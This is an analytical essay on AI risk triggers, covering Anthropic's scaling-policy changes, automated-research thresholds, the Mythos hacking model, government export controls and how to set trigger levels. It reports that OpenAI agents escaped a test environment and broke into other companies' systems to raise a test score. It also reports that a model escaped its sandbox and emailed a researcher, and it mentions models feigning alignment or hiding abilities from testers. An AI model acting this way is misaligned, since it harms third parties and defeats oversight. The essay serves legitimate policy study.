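Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025, the company ran all its models under ASL-2, training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and defending their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added stronger barriers to misuse and security against sophisticated non-state attackers. It was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

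A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it reached the capability threshold. When Anthropic switched these safeguards on, it explained that a model also needed them if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below the threshold. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to launch under this rule, and Anthropic hadn't established whether it had crossed the threshold.

The company had some notice. About three months earlier, when it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it judged that the model didn't need ASL-3 but that later models soon might. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then began preparing the safeguards before any model required them. It also knew roughly what to build, because its 2023 policy had defined ASL-3 in some detail twenty months before activation.

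The safeguards were running when Opus 4 came out. Classifiers checked requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of information about weapons. The classifiers were meant to prevent extended help with a whole weapons project, so they could let through single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around them. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including a rule that two people must approve access and a limit on how fast data could leave the system.

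Nobody has established whether the alarm was correct. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models now passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that those tests couldn't show the risk was high either. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that quick tests become less useful near a tripwire. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether the risk was high, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

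A false alarm would have been tolerable. The classifiers used moderately more computing power, sometimes blocked legitimate questions, and took a lot of staff time because teams across the company had to change how they worked. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, thinks the company wouldn't have made its models so hard to misuse without the policy, though he isn't sure the goal deserved so much effort. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* suggests that safeguards also need attention after a trigger is reached.

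This trigger would have worked even if ability had jumped suddenly between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, because the safeguards were ready at launch. But the case was easy in one respect, since Anthropic had the resources to respond without anyone else's help.

### The February 2026 policy revision

The higher levels were much harder to meet. The policy left ASL-4 and ASL-5 largely undefined, but people at Anthropic generally took them to require protection against state-backed hackers. According to Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

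Anthropic had about two years of warning, but the response takes several years, so it could keep its promise only by pausing. It dropped the promise instead in February 2026, before its models reached those levels.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models entered a "zone of ambiguity", where they had clearly approached a threshold but nobody could say whether they had passed it. Anthropic couldn't make a strong case to others while it was unsure itself, and the slow studies prolonged the doubt. Governments had also moved slowly, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Finally, Anthropic argued that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 security, the level meant to protect against the most capable states, was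 "currently not possible".

GovAI also reports the argument that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because it would then have to adopt very costly safeguards or stop work. Karnofsky thinks staff can write more honest risk reports when no conclusion has such drastic consequences. This incentive is a problem for any trigger that a company judges for itself. Anthropic responded by removing the consequence, but it could instead have let someone outside the company judge whether a model had crossed the threshold.

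Many critics object more to the broken promise than to the new policy. Mowshowitz collects their evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear", and quoted a policy line containing the words "we commit to pause". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some critics add that people made career decisions because of the promise, though Karnofsky says he has seen few specific examples.

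Anthropic's defenders point out that the policy always allowed revisions and contained an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version on, if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own as long as it admitted the danger and pressed the US government to regulate. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that they would never move. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look alarmist and its competitors would benefit. GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first, but decided admitting it was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't honour.

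Habryka agrees that the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still thinks a company should be held accountable for breaking a promise. That seems fair, because the new policy permits more than the old escape clause did. The clause let Anthropic cross a threshold after a less careful competitor had done so, and Mowshowitz notes that the new policy lets it cross first. A government that relies on a company's if-then commitment must now allow for the chance that the company will rewrite the commitment as the threshold gets close.

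The dispute continues. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed a statement about the risks Anthropic is taking. The organisers published the statement in November, the day before the company first sold shares to the public.

### The threshold for automated research

In its latest risk report, from August 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models had not met the threshold for automated research, which they can meet by doubling the pace of AI progress. The company estimated the speedup at less than a factor of two and rated the risk as low. But it was less confident than before because its clearest tests had stopped registering improvements.

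Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company had no plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, but it wasn't slowing development in general.

The private version of the report was less reassuring about research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two, and that Anthropic thought it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR read this version and calculated from one of its indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that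 the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty. In a separate assessment published on the same day as its review, METR estimated the speed-up at about two as of October, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was that a composite of test scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, though that estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR assumed task difficulty was distributed. Such measurements are too imprecise to identify the month in which a company passed a factor of two, so research speed has its own zone of ambiguity.

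The public had very little notice. Zinner compared successive versions of Anthropic's investor prospectus. On 2 November the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had done so. It also admitted that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only afterwards.

Meeting the threshold had little immediate effect. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications, and at this stage its policy mainly calls for security research, record-keeping and further reports.

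### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Some of these flaws had gone undetected for nearly two decades, according to Axios. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software.

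Anthropic's scaling policy had no threshold that required this. Earlier versions had listed hacking only as an ability under assessment, and the February revision removed it. One of Karnofsky's six tripwires from 2024, on software vulnerabilities, would have been suitable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, in August, Mowshowitz still found it odd that the company left hacking out of its core threats, though he understood the argument that hacking isn't catastrophic enough on its own.

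Whether Mythos was a jump depends on the ability. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), estimated that it was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting security flaws, but found it unclear how much better it was in practice at discovering them. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after its predecessor and Mythos two months after that. He thought this might be the start of an acceleration but that it was too early to tell. An unusually large training run could also put one model ahead of the trend without changing the trend.

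Progress was probably fast and continuous, with a real jump in one skill. On the earlier trend, the same ability would have appeared around November 2026. Its early arrival is a bad surprise for someone planning a response, but the strongest form of the threshold picture predicts a much larger surprise, with years of progress arriving at once.

A modest gain in ability can make a large difference to attackers. The security company Palo Alto Networks argues, according to The Decoder, that a gain which sounds incremental turned AI from a helpful assistant into an autonomous operator. If a model can do nine of an attack's ten steps, it is useful only to someone with the skill to do the tenth. Once it can do that step too, it is useful to anyone. Similarly, at Infante's translation firm, a small improvement in accuracy removed the need for a person.

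No economic statistic gave useful warning that a model was about to become much better at hacking, including the slowly widening employment gap among young workers in exposed jobs and the fast growth in AI companies' revenue. The closest economic sign was the growing use of AI to write software, because a model that understands code well enough to write it may also be able to break it. But an official who noticed this in 2025 could not have used it to predict when a model like Mythos would arrive.

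Anthropic gave defenders extra warning by holding the model back. Palo Alto Networks first expected attackers to have comparable abilities in about six months, but later concluded that it would happen considerably sooner. Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use after only two months. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. Two months may be enough to fix a known flaw in well-maintained software, but many organisations take longer than that to install the fix.

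### The export-control order

Three days after that launch, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. An executive order in June had called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

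The episode confirms that a government with existing powers can respond within days. This one had the authority to act and a response to impose, but it had published no trigger. It hadn't stated what signal it would watch, what level would make it act or how it would measure whether a model had reached that level. Anthropic couldn't have prepared to meet a standard that nobody had written down, and outsiders couldn't check what had changed by 1 July. In November 2026 the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

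Unlike a fixed rule, discretion lets officials respond to a danger nobody foresaw. Anthropic's policy had no hacking threshold, so a law that only enforced companies' policies might not have covered Mythos. But a government could keep emergency powers for surprises and publish triggers for the dangers it already knows about. Companies could then build safeguards, which takes most of the response time, before a trigger is reached.

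### The security incident at OpenAI

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of at least two other companies. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause training its models.

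No metric had required that pause. In September, about two months later, OpenAI first declared that a model had reached its Critical level. The cybersecurity test could have provided a warning, but the agents caused the harm while taking the test. A company that tests for dangerous abilities therefore needs to contain each model as if it already had them.

OpenAI could have learned from a milder case. According to The Next Web, Anthropic withheld an earlier model when its most capable system escaped from its test environment and emailed a researcher. The escape was a sign that agents could get past their developers' barriers, even though no company had a threshold for it.

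The incident fits Kokotajlo's expectation that smaller accidents and public alarm would give warning even if GDP didn't. It also affected people more than the published metrics had. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and later said companies might have to slow AI development to give society time to adapt. OpenAI started rewriting its safety framework, and Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk.

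Accidents are still a poor substitute for triggers. The first serious accident may do irreversible damage, and a company may be able to keep a small one secret. Requiring developers to report all escapes from test environments, including harmless ones, would give earlier warning than waiting for an escape that affects other companies.

### Retroactive commitments and moving goalposts

Anthropic's revisions raise the broader worry that companies will move a threshold whenever a model gets close to it. A proposal on LessWrong, called retroactive if-then commitments, offers a test for this. Under this proposal, people would ask what commitments they would have written a few years ago, and then do what they would have promised.

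The proposal is based on a hypothetical commitment, made in 2020, to pause AI development if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done this or come close. On this view, companies should therefore pause until safety researchers agree on a remedy and the companies have applied it. They should do so even if no model met the exact condition, because the purpose of the commitment is to stop when AI looks potentially dangerous.

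One could reply that the early tripwires were badly specified. Someone writing in 2020 might not have distinguished a model that lies in a test designed to provoke lying from one that pursues a hidden goal for months. Both are worrying, but they may call for different responses. High scores on biology quizzes also once seemed a better sign of danger than they proved to be. Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who invents a 2020 commitment today already knows which conditions models have met.

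Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who might misuse it, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic thought its models might give such people significant help, but that they did not meet the new threshold. The models may well have met the old threshold.

According to GovAI, Anthropic's February revision also removed a threshold for automated research and the duty attached to it. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic would have had to publish a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The company's risk reports may still cover some of the same ground.

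These changes don't prove bad faith. The new definitions are more specific, which should make them easier to check, and a company ought to change a test it has found uninformative. But readers can't easily tell whether a change improves or weakens a threshold when the same company writes the threshold, judges the model and bears the consequences. Companies could address this by reporting, for a year or two after each change, whether their models would have met the old wording as well as the new.

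### Short warning or unwillingness to act

To separate the two kinds of failure, we can ask whether another year of notice would have changed the outcome. The answers below are judgements.

| Case | Notice | Would another year have helped? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards | About three months, with the standard written twenty months before | Very little | Nobody could confirm the alarm |
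| Policy revision | About two years expected before the higher thresholds | Probably not enough | Unwillingness to pause alone |
| Automated research | Eight days in public | Yes, for outside checks and security work | Imprecise measurement and a weak response |
| Claude Mythos Preview | None in public before the announcement | Yes, for fixing software | Short warning and no threshold for hacking |
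| Export-control order | Two months after Mythos, three days after the wider launch | Only if officials had used it to write a rule | No published trigger |
| OpenAI incident | None from any metric, though Anthropic had seen a milder case | Probably not much | Poor containment |

The clearest explanation for the trouble with Mythos is that the warning was short. The model arrived months before the trend suggested it would, and defenders needed time to repair old software. But the lack of a hacking threshold was a choice, since Karnofsky had proposed one about a year and a half earlier.

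The policy revision involved both failures. Two years was too short to build defences against the most capable states, but it was plenty of time to prepare a pause, which a company can start within days. Anthropic had reasons for refusing to pause alone, and competition may make them good ones. Only a rule that also bound its competitors, not more warning, could have removed those reasons.

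## Setting the trigger level when either picture may be wrong

A rule that binds every company still needs a trigger level. If the level is too high, the response comes after the danger. If it is too low, people pay for a response they don't need yet and take the next alarm less seriously. A short calculation gives a sensible level on the gradual picture, but on the threshold picture a level set the same way can give no warning, so other parts of the plan have to make up for the lack of warning.

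### A level for the gradual picture

The AI Futures Project has a simple model for predicting when AI will be able to replace human coders. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point when the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model uses coding uplift, which is hard to measure, as METR's trials and Anthropic's surveys showed. An engineer without AI has an uplift of 1x, so AI's contribution is uplift minus 1. The model assumes that this contribution doubles every d months until uplift reaches U, the level at which AI can replace the coders. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a U of 20x. On those estimates, AI's contribution must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so uplift would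 reach U in May 2028.

To find a trigger level, run the model backwards. L months before the end, AI's contribution is L/d doublings short of U − 1, so:

trigger level = 1 + (U − 1) × 2^(−L/d)

If d = 5 months, a trigger that gives twelve months' notice must fire 2.4 doublings early. Halving 19 that many times gives 3.6, and adding 1 puts the trigger at 4.6x. If d = 3.5 months, it must fire 3.4 doublings early, which lowers the trigger to 2.8x. A faster trend needs a lower trigger because more of the growth happens in the final year.

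| Notice needed | Trigger level if d = 5 months | Trigger level if d = 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13.5x | 11.5x |
| 6 months | 9.3x | 6.8x |
| 12 months | 4.6x | 2.8x |
| 24 months | 1.7x | 1.2x |
| 36 months | 1.1x | 1.02x |

The bottom rows matter for slow responses, such as a new law on the pace of AI research, which might take two to four years. No study can reliably tell an uplift of 1.02x from none, so a government that needs three years' notice has to start work without waiting for this signal.

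The shorter doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. AI's contribution, the uplift above 1x, grew twelvefold from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. But the last survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to two other researchers who thought growth was slower.

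Suppose a government wants twelve months' notice. If uplift is now 2x, it should wait about nine more months under a doubling time (d) of 5, or about three under a d of 3.5. If uplift is now 4x, the 4.6x trigger (d = 5) will fire in about six weeks, and the 2.8x trigger (d = 3.5) should have fired almost three months ago. Estimates of 2x and 4x were both in circulation in August 2026.

U is uncertain too. In the full version of the model, its median is 32x, which would raise the twelve-month triggers to 6.9x and 3.9x. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog thinks managers may start asking AI instead of employees well before 32x, but can also imagine the best coders going far beyond 32x before any manager does. Raising U from 20x to 32x shifts the date by only two and a half to three and a half months, because AI's contribution grows so quickly near the end.

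### Checking the parameters in November

With Kokotajlo's values, uplift should have reached about 2.5x by November 2026. The evidence that month came mostly from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which measured overall progress rather than coding. METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7x acceleration attributable to AI. In August, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

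Doubling the overall pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on computing power as well as algorithms, so if better algorithms account for the whole acceleration, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required speedup in labour may now be around 10x. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12x. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

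Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts the 12x figure, which came from Slack polls that staff answered with emoji. Tadepalli calculates that a company whose researchers worked even seven times as fast with AI would rather fire 98% of them than give up AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount to keep frontier AI, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x. But the full speed-up must be larger, because OpenAI's question compared frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI.

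Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments than the earlier trend would suggest, since that makes sense once they become more productive. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling computing power for experiments relative to trend speeds up overall progress by 1.24x with no extra help from AI.

We can put these figures into the coding formula as a rough test, although speeding up research labour isn't quite the same as speeding up coding. At 10x, only about one doubling remains, so AI could replace coders in four to five months, and a twelve-month trigger should have fired long ago. At 1.3x, replacement is still 21 to 30 months away. The November evidence favours the shorter doubling time, at least at Anthropic, but it doesn't establish the current level. A trigger written in August with d = 5 would now need revision.

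### False alarms and late detection

The formula also gives the number of months by which a measurement error shifts the trigger. Suppose true uplift is 2x and d is 5. A survey estimate of 4x overstates AI's contribution threefold, so the trigger fires about eight months early. A trial estimate of 1.2x understates it fivefold, so the trigger fires nearly twelve months late, leaving none of the intended notice.

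Tests of models can also err in both directions. A model can look more able than it is because it has memorised the questions. Karnofsky points out in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment that a model may also seem to lack an ability because testers haven't found the right prompts or tools. Testers can reduce this second error by trying hard to get the model's best performance.

Getting the trend wrong has a similar effect. If officials assume a doubling time of 5 months (d = 5) and set the trigger at 4.6x, but the true doubling time is 3.5 months, they get a little over eight months' notice instead of twelve. If they assume 3.5 months and the true doubling time is 5 months, they act about five months earlier than needed.

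The time between tests also reduces the margin. If companies measure uplift every three months, uplift could pass the trigger the day after a measurement and go unnoticed until the next one. A model may also arrive ahead of the trend, as Mythos did by about seven months in one skill. In that case, a twelve-month trigger would leave only two months for the response with quarterly tests, and would fire a month too late with six-monthly tests.

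Detection can be slower than the schedule suggests. If Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold for automated research by 15 July, as METR thought plausible, the company took almost four months to say so.

Forecasts can also be too low more than once in a row. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 performed well above its author's expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then exceeded the author's updated expectations. Extrapolations can also be far too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes inside companies with the length projected from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the projections are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A trigger based on those projections would fire long before AI could do real work of the same length.

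It is therefore better to build the notice from its parts:

notice needed = response time + time between tests + allowance for trend error

A pause under existing powers takes up to four months. Adding the three months between tests and seven months for a model as far ahead as Mythos brings the total to fourteen. The trigger level then falls to 3.7x if d is 5 and 2.2x if d is 3.5. Both levels are lower than those for twelve months, so they will produce more false alarms.

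### When the signal stays flat

Everything so far assumes that uplift rises steadily towards U, but it could stall and then jump. For example, a piece of software might take an engineer ten hours, with six spent writing the code and four reviewing and testing it. If AI gets better at writing until it takes no time, but nobody trusts it to do the review, the job still takes four hours, so uplift climbs to 2.5x and stops there. If a new model then becomes reliable enough to review its own code without a person, uplift jumps past 20x. Neither the 2.8x trigger nor the 4.6x trigger would fire before the jump.

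Updating the formula would make matters worse, because AI's contribution would seem to double more and more slowly as uplift levelled off. If an analyst re-estimated d at twelve months, the formula would raise the twelve-month trigger to 10.5x shortly before AI replaced the engineers.

The full AI Futures Model has a setting for whether coding automation happens gradually or nearly all at once as models improve. But the early data can look the same either way, and nobody can tell from them which setting is right.

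Programmers have already seen a small jump of this kind. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes how the coding models of November 2025 changed the way its author worked. It quotes the developer Simon Willison, who thought the models had improved only incrementally but in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", after which they could solve many much harder problems. The models were still far from replacing programmers, but they were more useful than anyone extrapolating from the usefulness of previous models would have expected.

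### The two mismatches

A trigger can fail because its designers prepared for the wrong picture, even if they measured everything correctly.

A trigger set for gradual change fires too late if a jump comes. Triggers based on the unemployment rate, GDP or average uplift all have this problem, because these indicators reflect changes that have already built up.

If lawmakers expect a jump and change is gradual, a trigger that compares each model only with the previous one may never fire. Suppose a law requires a safety review for any model that makes research at least twice as fast as the previous model did, and each new model makes it 1.3 times as fast. After six releases, research is 4.8 times as fast as at the start, and no model has needed a review. If the law compared every model with the original instead, the third release would need a review, because research would already be 2.2 times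 as fast as at the start.

A fixed baseline doesn't help when the change is spread across many companies. A hundred firms could each sell a model that replaces a few kinds of clerical work. Together, the models might remove most clerical jobs even though none of them is near a threshold for replacing whole occupations.

| | If change is gradual | If change comes in a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger on accumulated change | Fires in time, if the level allows for response and error | Fires after the jump |
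| Trigger on one model's ability | May never fire | Fires in time, if testers find the ability before anyone uses the model |

### How likely does a jump have to be?

Whether to act before a signal appears depends on how likely a jump is and how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that needless early action does 5 units of harm and acting too late does 100. In a gradual world, waiting does no harm because the trigger fires in time, while in a threshold world, early action prevents all 100 units of harm.

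Let p be the chance of a threshold world. Acting early has an expected loss of 5 × (1 − p), and waiting has an expected loss of 100 × p. The two are equal when p = 5/105, so acting early is better when p exceeds about 5%. If the loss from needless action is 50 instead of 5, the break-even value of p rises to 50/150, or one third.

| Cost of needless early action | Chance of a threshold world above which acting early is better |
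|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 100 | 50% |

Someone who thinks the threshold picture is probably wrong should therefore still support precautions with small downsides. If p is 10%, testing models before internal use would be worthwhile with a downside of 5, but a long pause with a downside of 50 would not.

The example assumes that early action works completely, which makes it look better than it often is. If the action prevented only a fifth of the loss, a measure costing 5 would need at least a 20% chance of a threshold world to be worthwhile, and one costing 50 would need at least 71%. A precaution that costs 5 a year will also have cost 50 after ten years without a jump, so p should be the chance that a jump comes while the precaution is in force.

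People will disagree most about the 100. Someone who thinks late action could mean human extinction would put the figure much higher, and almost any precaution would then be justified. If they expect mainly unemployment, which a government can partly repair afterwards, they would put it lower. It makes sense to do the calculation separately for each kind of harm.

### What each remedy costs

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, and also bad if it has no fallback in case superintelligence takes longer. Similarly, a set of triggers is bad if it works only when the gradual picture is right or only when the threshold picture is. Several methods can make triggers less dependent on either picture, but all have drawbacks.

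A plan can call for a response when any one of several signals fires. Suppose there are four, each with a 70% chance of detecting a real danger and a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year. If their errors are independent, at least one will detect the danger 99% of the time, but the chance of a false alarm rises to 19%. Requiring two signals cuts false alarms to 1.4% and still detects the danger 92% of the time. A response that causes little disruption could require one signal, and a more disruptive one could require two. Sarma and colleagues similarly consider combining several imperfect signals more important than finding a single definitive one. But errors are rarely independent. If all four signals measure accumulated change, they can all miss a sudden jump, so at least one should come from testing new models directly.

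**Rates of change.** A trigger based on how fast a measure is changing can fire while the measure is still low, and it doesn't require knowing U. But estimates of the rate are noisy. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate of 1.9x had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, and fell to 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. A trigger at 1.5x would have fired on the main estimate but not on the one that included all developers.

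A few data points can also fit more than one explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fit the data quite well. Anyone who read the jump as part of the trend would overestimate future progress.

A rise in the rate may have nothing to do with automation either. In a comment in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, when AI agents were too weak to do much research. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025 and might be the same one-off gain from the same training method.

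If so, an alarm about automated research would have been false, but progress would still have been twice as fast, and any safety margin meant to last a year would have lasted six months. So a trigger for shortening testing intervals or widening margins shouldn't require proof that AI caused the acceleration. Proof of the cause matters more for predicting whether the acceleration will continue.

Computing power is an input to training, so it gives a signal before a model exists and is useful under either picture. But because algorithms keep improving, a compute threshold might have to fall about tenfold every two years to cover the same abilities, and lowering it that fast would bring in many harmless models and small developers. If Tadepalli is right about experimental computing, a government should also ask how much computing each company uses for experiments, since an increase could speed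 up research without any unusually large training run.

**Keeping safeguards in force until the developer shows that its model is safe** requires no forecast or alarm, because the safeguards are already working when a jump happens. However, every developer pays for them, including those whose models turn out to be harmless, and they could stay in force for many years if nobody knows how to show that a powerful model is safe. By the calculation above, this remedy suits measures that are cheap or that protect against irreversible losses, such as the theft of a model.

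**Fixed review dates.** The parameters go out of date quickly. Three months after the model came out, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for replacing coders from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because of a shorter estimated doubling time for METR's time horizon. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. But frequent reviews take experts' time and give companies regular chances to lobby for a higher trigger. If a review ends without agreement, the lower level should apply, so that nobody gains by causing a deadlock.

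| Remedy | If change is gradual | If change comes in a jump | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several signals | Fires earlier | Helps only if one signal tests models directly | More false alarms |
| Rates of change | Fires while levels are low | Fires during or after the jump | Noise and one-off gains |
| Inputs such as compute | Fires early but needs constant revision | Fires before the model exists | Burdens harmless models |
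| Safeguards until the developer shows safety | Already working | Already working | Everyone pays, perhaps for years |
| Fixed review dates | Keep the level accurate | Help little by themselves | Experts' time and lobbying |

### One set of triggers in two worlds

The triggers below combine these remedies, and their numbers are illustrative. They follow Sarma and colleagues' recommendation to time each action by the evidence most relevant to it, so that changes in capability guide security measures and observed effects in the labour market guide help for workers.

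| Part | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | A developer trains any frontier model | Strong security, sealed testing and a 60-day wait before the model may help with research |
| Single model | Testers find that it can finish research projects lasting several weeks without help, or can't rule this out | The wait continues until a regulator ends it |
| Accumulated change, measured quarterly | Coding uplift reaches 2.2x; AI leads half of a company's research; progress reaches 1.5 times its 2024 pace | One signal: inspectors investigate and companies prepare limits on research computing. Two signals: the limits take effect |
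| Economic | Average unemployment reaches 5.5%, or rises half a point above its lowest level in the past year | Unemployment benefits last longer |
| Review | Every three months | Experts update d, U and the trigger levels |

In the gradual world, suppose uplift starts at 2x and AI's contribution doubles every five months, so that AI can replace coders in month 21. The measurement in month 3 shows 2.5x, so the first signal fires 18 months before that point and companies start preparing the limits. AI starts leading half the research in month 8, and the measurement in month 9 detects this. Even if the limits take another four months to come into force, they will apply eight months before AI can replace the coders.

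The economic part works more slowly, and how much it is needed depends on the speed of automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models three gradual paths to 2030. On the modest path, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. The benefit trigger would stay off, which is reasonable because few people need the help. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. If cognitive workers made up half the workforce, their unemployment alone would push the national rate close to 10%, so benefits would have been extended well before then. On the middle path, GDP rises by 8% and cognitive employment falls by 4%, but it is harder to predict whether the trigger would activate because unemployment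 depends on how quickly people find other work.

In the threshold world, uplift stays at 1.8x, AI leads 30% of the research and progress is only slightly faster than in 2024, so no quarterly signal fires. In month 14 a company finishes training a model that can do a researcher's whole job. Without the permanent rules, staff could put it to work the same day, and the next quarterly measurement would come in month 15, after the model had been improving its successors for weeks.

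Under the rules, the model is in sealed testing behind strong security. Testers have 60 days to discover what it can do. If they succeed, the wait continues, because a government may need up to four months to confirm the danger and order a pause. Benefits would start a month or two after any mass layoffs.

The set can still fail if the model hides its ability from the testers, or if a developer in another country trains a similar model without such rules. In the gradual world, the permanent part also costs money during the early months without bringing any benefit. The wait would do little harm there, but strong security would slow researchers' work every day.

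### Which observations should change the odds

Evidence should shift belief between the pictures only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Stable employment is therefore weak evidence for either picture, since both allow for several years of it.

Better evidence comes from how AI's usefulness changes as models improve. The gradual picture becomes more likely if each modest gain on tests brings a modest gain in the work people get done, while the threshold picture becomes more likely if usefulness stays flat through several models and then jumps. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from METR's findings that a moderate rise in capability recently brought a large rise in AI's research labour. That points towards the threshold picture for AI research, provided METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration.

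Davidson also thinks the findings rule out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop AI labour from speeding up research much at all, though a shortage could still slow research later. If the pace of research levelled off while AI's share of the work kept rising, that would suggest the shortage had arrived, and a jump in pace would become less likely.

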